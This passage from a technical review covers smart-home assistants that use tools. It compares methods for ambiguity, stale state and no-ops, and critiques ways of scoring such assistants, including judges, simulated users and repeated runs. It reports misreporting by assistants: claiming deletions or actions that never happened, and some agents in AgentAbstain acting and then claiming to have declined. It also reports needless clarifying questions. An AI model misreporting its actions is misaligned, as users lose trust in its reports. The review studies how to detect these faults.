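| Change its colour | Lamp identified | Colour changed |

Before offering anything, the software lists the user's possible goals with a confidence for each. It offers only the question if

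$$p_1 < \tau \quad \text{or} \quad p_1 - p_2 < \delta$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest confidences. With thresholds of, say, $\tau = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.2$, "Turn on the bedroom lamp" would go as follows:

1. The possible goals are "front lamp on" and "back lamp on", each with a confidence of 0.5. Both conditions for asking hold, so the model sees only "Ask which lamp". It can't guess, because it has no command that turns on a lamp.
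2. The user answers "the back one". The software marks the lamp as identified.
3. The software finds the shortest route to "lamp on", which is to read the lamp and then turn it on. It offers only the reading.
4. If the lamp is off, the software offers "Turn on the lamp". If the lamp is already on, the goal holds and no command is needed.

The method never gives the model the colour command, because that command doesn't lead to the goal. For a lock, a stricter version would require more confidence before offering "unlock".

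Suresh Babu and Shukla tested six ways of choosing which tools a model can see, using seven models and 120 tasks. Models completed 97.0% of tasks with GIST-CMTF, compared with 53.5% when they could see every tool and 80.1% with a filter that always accepted the most likely goal. On ambiguous requests, models using that filter carried out the wrong goal 46.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% with GIST-CMTF. Part of this improvement comes from fixing a problem that filtering creates, since models that could see every tool never carried out a wrong goal by the same measure, though they failed in other ways.

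On clear requests, however, GIST-CMTF asked a needless question in 16.8% of cases and completed 94.6%, while a filter that simply matched the request to the most similar goal completed 98.9%.

The test also favours the method. The method's rules for detecting ambiguity look for vague verbs such as "handle" and "take care of", and the ambiguous test requests use those same verbs. The tools were simulated and always had exactly the effects listed.

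### When the written record is out of date

An assistant that keeps a written record of state can still act on old values. Guo and colleagues found this with an earlier version of OODA-Tool, which kept a record but had no strict rule about replaced values. In test cases where a value had changed, the 4-billion-parameter model used the old value every time. The error disappeared after the researchers had the record mark old values as "superseded" and had the software block any call that used one.

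The fix doesn't help with a light turned off at the wall, because nothing then marks "on" as superseded.

In GIST-CMTF, the descriptions list what each action makes true but not what it makes false. Once the model has read the lamp's setting, "setting known" stays in the record, even if someone has since pressed the switch. A developer could let such entries expire after a few seconds, or remove them whenever the home reports an event, so that the software would again offer the action that reads the setting. Neither study tested changes made by someone else.

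### Unfamiliar tasks and stronger models

StateAlign's gains carried over best to other tests. All five models it was tried on improved on BFCL and When2Call, and the researchers found no questions shared between those tests and the training examples. The model's success at looking up missing information before acting also rose, from 75.2% to 88.2%, but this is weaker evidence because those test cases came from the training examples.

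OODA-Tool carried over less well to new tasks. On new combinations of tools within ToolDial, it did better than direct training, but even the 14-billion-parameter model scored only 1.85% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Lu and colleagues measured 45.5% for a Qwen3-8B that had no further training but reasoned before acting. The test set-ups differ, but a gap that large suggests that OODA-Tool's narrow training, or the lack of reasoning, lowered its score far more than the four stages raised it.

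Restructuring also helped stronger models less. On turns with missing information, OODA-Tool's advantage over direct training shrank from 15.9 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 3.6 at 14 billion. GIST-CMTF raised Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 29.2% to 98.3%, but Claude Opus 4.8's rate was already 97.5% with every tool visible.

The training methods show no such clear decline, but nobody has tested them on models of that strength. StateAlign added 8.5, 9.8 and 7.3 points on BFCL for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion. Training requires access to a model's weights, so a company that rents its model from another developer may be able to use only GIST-CMTF or a separate clarifier.

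### Failures that none of the methods test

All five methods try to reduce guessing, and Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier only for this. Every request in their test was deliberately vague, so the results don't show how often the clarifier would interrupt someone whose request was clear.

No-ops received much less attention. StateAlign's "finished" examples teach a model to stop after its own call has succeeded. This is close to recognising that a light is already on, but Lu and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for these examples. Steering reduced over-calling in small models, but it also lacks a separate success rate for no-ops.

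None of the studies tested whether an assistant undoes a mistaken action. StateAlign and OODA-Tool train models to respond to errors that a tool reports, but a tool reports no error when the assistant turns on the wrong lamp. Idempotency keys and verified calls address a separate problem, lost confirmations, outside the model.

Lu and colleagues' way of building pairs could cover both gaps. One pair could contain the same request, once with the kitchen light off and once with it on. Another could contain the correction "sorry, I meant the back one" with two different histories, one in which the front lamp was off before the original request and one in which it was already on. The assistant should turn the front lamp off again only in the first history.

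## What each way of scoring can and cannot detect

Pairs like these are useful only if the scoring can distinguish a good response from a bad one, and every common scoring method misses some mistakes. The small home from the beginning, with two bedroom lamps, a kitchen light, a speaker and a routine named "morning", is enough to show which mistakes each method misses.

### The five requests under five methods

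The methods work as follows:

- Exact comparison checks the assistant's commands against a reference, character by character.
- A final-state check compares the home at the end of the conversation with what the user wanted.
- An authorised-change check, as in SABench, goes through the call trace and flags every successful change that the user didn't permit. It ignores readings, failed calls and idempotent calls.
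- Dialogue-act classification has a model judge read the reply and label it as confirming, asking or another act.
- A paired test, as in AgentAbstain, checks both the calls and the reply, and adds a nearly identical request that needs a different response. The assistant has to get both requests right.

The table applies each way of scoring to typical mistakes. The bedroom lamp request appears three times because it can go wrong in several ways. In a second correction, the user changes the device instead of the value.

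| Request | What the assistant does | Exact code | Final state | Authorised changes | Dialogue act | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the bedroom lamp" | Turns on the front one, which happens to be right, and confirms | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The same | Turns on the front one, then asks which bedroom | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| The same | Asks which bedroom, but only because it asks about everything | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
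| "Turn on the kitchen light" (already on) | Sends "on" and claims to have turned it on | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "Set the speaker to 50", "sorry, I meant 30" | Sets 30 without first restoring 15 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "Turn on the back lamp", "sorry, I meant the front one" | Turns on the front lamp and leaves the back one on | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
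| "Delete the gym routine" (none exists) | Sends nothing and claims to have deleted it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "Turn the kitchen light off" (someone already has, at the wall) | Sends "off" without checking and claims to have turned it off | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |

### Where the misses come from

Comparing final states cannot detect a no-op, because the call leaves the home in the expected state. For the same reason, it cannot detect a second "off" command sent after someone has already turned the light off at the wall switch. But if the user wants the light on and the assistant wrongly replies that it already is, the light stays off and the comparison detects the error.

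A check that runs only at the end of the conversation would pass a lucky guess, because the front lamp is on, as the user wanted. MIST would catch the guess because it compares states after every turn, and the correct state after an ambiguous request is an unchanged home.

A final-state check can't show whether the assistant reverted the speaker's volume change or overwrote it, but this matters little because the volume ends at 30 either way. When the correction names another device, skipping the revert leaves the back lamp on. The check catches this if it compares every device, not only the one the user named last.

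The authorised-change check misses no-ops because it ignores idempotent calls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* doesn't define "idempotent", but it presumably means calls that changed nothing. If it meant calls that have no further effect when repeated, which is the usual definition, the check would also ignore a command that turned on the wrong lamp. Ignoring calls that changed nothing suits a test of unauthorised changes. To count no-ops as well, a program can keep every call and compare the state just before and just after it.

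This check also detects only extra changes, not missing ones. It would miss the back lamp being left on, because the user had asked for it at first, so turning it on was authorised, and failing to turn it off again isn't a change. SABench uses a separate goal check to detect omissions. The check for extra changes records which item and fields changed, but not the new values, so setting the speaker to 15 would look the same as setting it to 30.

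Exact comparison catches nearly everything in the table, but it also rejects good responses, such as one that gives two correct commands in a different order from the reference. It misses the false claim about the gym routine because there is no code to compare.

The dialogue-act score has the opposite weakness, as it can miss an action that contradicts the reply. In the second row, the assistant asks a good clarifying question but has already turned on the lamp. Similarly, in some AgentAbstain runs, agents acted and then claimed to have declined. The judge that Chen and colleagues used for MIST is given the code as well as the reply, but its instructions define asking only by the question, so it might still accept this response.

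Only the paired test detects the assistant that asks about everything, because one of the paired requests needs no question when the home has only one bedroom lamp. The paired test does not detect the failure to restore the volume, because Liu and colleagues check whether an agent took the actions the user wanted, not whether every step was ideal.

### When people disagree with the rules

A check can work as designed and still enforce a rule that users disagree with. For SABench, three people judged 106 changes without seeing the program's results. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six, the program had flagged a change that the majority would have allowed. The raters answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, so the right answer was often unclear.

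Final-state checks agree with people less often. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. The participants rated 33% of the conversations that passed the final-state check as failures or partial successes, and rated 70.6% of those that failed the check as successes. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks, or from participants who overlooked an error in the records.

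### How reliable model judges are

Researchers often report agreement between a judge and people as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases where the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share where they would be expected to agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of replies and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

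Judges do best when they check one explicit point at a time. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, a judge that checked listed criteria reached a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that checked individual subgoals, using a majority vote over several runs.

Dialogue acts are harder, partly because people disagree about them. In *DigitalCoach* (2026), a study of computer coaching, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.69 with human annotators, who reached 0.79 among themselves. The number of labels also matters. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a model that sorted sentences into speech acts reached 0.53 with 51 labels and 0.88 with five broad ones.

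Model judges can have a good average score and still judge one type of conversational act badly. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a panel of three models, which reached 0.93 on requests for a solution but only 0.56 on questions that revealed a gap in knowledge. For a home assistant, a clarifying question is probably easy to recognise, but "The kitchen light is already on" is harder because it could be a status report or a refusal of a redundant request.

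MIST labels corrections "apologize_correct". Apologies are easy to spot, but they don't prove that the assistant restored anything. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people labelled models' replies to disagreement. Their agreement was 0.91 on explicit apologies, but only 0.54 on what happened to the disputed claim. The model judge did about as well on the claims, with 0.52.

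Judges also have trouble with long records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read, but had trouble following every action through a long log. It is safer to have a program check the call trace and use the judge only for the reply.

### Validating and correcting a judge

A judge's errors can shift a score in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good replies it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$ the share of bad replies it rejects. If an assistant's true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

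$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected score:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good replies and rejects 70% of bad ones. An assistant that is right half the time scores $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.84, so the measured gap is 24 points when the true gap is 40.

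People have to label a sample of replies to estimate the two rates. With 100 good and 100 bad replies in the sample, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the first assistant a corrected score of 50%, give or take about 9 points. Running the judge on more unlabelled replies can't reduce that margin.

The sample also has to include replies from each assistant being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same rates ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

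A random sample would contain few examples of rare acts. If 2% of replies should be corrections, 300 random replies would contain about six, so it is better to label a fixed number of replies for each act. The labellers should also work under the same conditions as the judge. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using only the information the judge had, without seeing its verdicts. They also marked whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly.

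Running a judge several times can reveal that its labels are unstable, but it doesn't replace human labels. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three runs of one classifier on 34,882 utterances gave identical labels in only 40.9% of cases. MIST runs its judge at the least random setting, which makes the labels easier to reproduce but not necessarily correct.

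### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou and colleagues also ran their 165 tasks with 31 language models simulating the customer. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers made the agent's work easier than real customers would. People tend to start with something like "I need help with a return", while simulators often give the name, email address and order number at once. Short turns made up 29.0% of people's messages but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators were also more polite, and they tended to change the subject when people would have complained.

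A simulated user that always says "the front bedroom lamp" never tests whether a home assistant will ask which lamp is meant. The assistant's ability to undo mistakes also goes untested if the simulated user moves on without mentioning them.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

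Better instructions may not make simulated users more realistic overall. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like the people they had studied. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and real people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to check that the agents rank in the same order.

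### What repeated runs add

An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time sounds dependable, but a household repeats the same requests every day. If each attempt is independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

or 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time on each attempt.

This calculation applies to a single task. An average of 90% over many tasks could mean several things:

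| How the assistant reaches an average of 90% | Tasks solved eight times running |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, and 20% succeed half the time | 80% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, and 10% never do | 90% |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate the chance for each task first and average afterwards. If an assistant solves a task in $C$ of $N$ runs, the unbiased estimate of its chance of $k$ successes in a row is

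$$\frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

For 9 successes in 10 runs and $k = 8$, this gives $9/45 = 20\%$, while raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%. If an assistant's true success rate is 90%, the correct figure is 43%, and the first method's estimates average 43% over many tasks. Low estimates such as 20% are offset by the times the assistant succeeds in all 10 runs, which count as 100%. The simpler method would average about 55%.

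Running the same tasks more times doesn't replace testing more tasks. In an example with 20 simulated tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the average. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look about three times as precise as it was.

Repeating a test also separates occasional slips from errors the assistant makes every time, which retrying won't fix. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks where they had to go ahead, stop or divert. Eleven of the 13 agents did not get any "divert" task right all three times, and the failures tended to recur.

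### A test of all four behaviours

A combined test can use one kind of matched pair for each behaviour. In each pair, the user's words are the same and only the home or its history differs.

| Behaviour | Request | Acting is right | Holding back is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the state | "Turn on the kitchen light", after an earlier reading showed it on | Someone has since switched it off at the wall | Nobody has touched it |
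| Leaving things alone | "Turn on the kitchen light", with the current state in the prompt | The light is off | The light is on |
| Asking | "Turn on the bedroom lamp" | The home has one bedroom lamp, which is off | It has two, both off |
| Undoing | "Turn on the back lamp", then "sorry, I meant the front one" | The back lamp was off at the start, so it should go off again | The back lamp was already on, so it should stay on |

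In the last pair the front lamp has to come on in both versions, and only the treatment of the back lamp differs.

The test gives each response three separate marks. The first covers the decision, meaning which devices the assistant tried to change and in which direction. A program reads this from the full call trace, including rejected calls and no-ops. The second covers the reply, and a validated judge labels it. To pass a pair, the assistant must get the decision and the reply right in both versions. The third covers the code, meaning whether each command was valid and had the right value. An assistant that correctly chooses the front lamp but misspells a setting passes on the decision and fails on the code.

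A control request that leaves the assistant nothing to decide can confirm where the fault lies. Failure on "Send the command that turns on the front bedroom lamp", for example, points to a problem with writing commands.

Fixed policies provide the baselines. MIST's do-nothing strategy beat several models on final state, so a high score needs something to compare it with. For one pair of each kind, with the state checked right after the assistant's response to the last request shown, the results would be:

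| Policy | Final state correct | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Always ask | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Obey every request literally, guess when unsure, never revert | 6 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

The literal policy scores 75% on final state without showing any of the four behaviours. It fails the first two pairs because it sends "on" to a light that is already on, the third because it guesses, and the last because it leaves the back lamp on.

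These rules count every call that changes nothing as a mistake, which suits a simulated home. For real bulbs that sometimes miss commands, the test could allow the extra call but still require an honest reply.

Each behaviour needs many different pairs. A pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way with 100 pairs, and about 17 points with 35, which is roughly how many AgentAbstain has for each reason to hold back. Running each pair eight times would show which ones the assistant passes every time. Rerunning the versions where the assistant should act, but with a lost confirmation as in UndoBench, would also test recovery from faults.

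The corrections should come from a script, because a simulated user may not object to a mistake. People, including some with accents the synthetic voices don't cover, should then repeat a sample of the pairs aloud and in their own words. The results should list the four behaviours separately, with pass rates for each version and for the pair.
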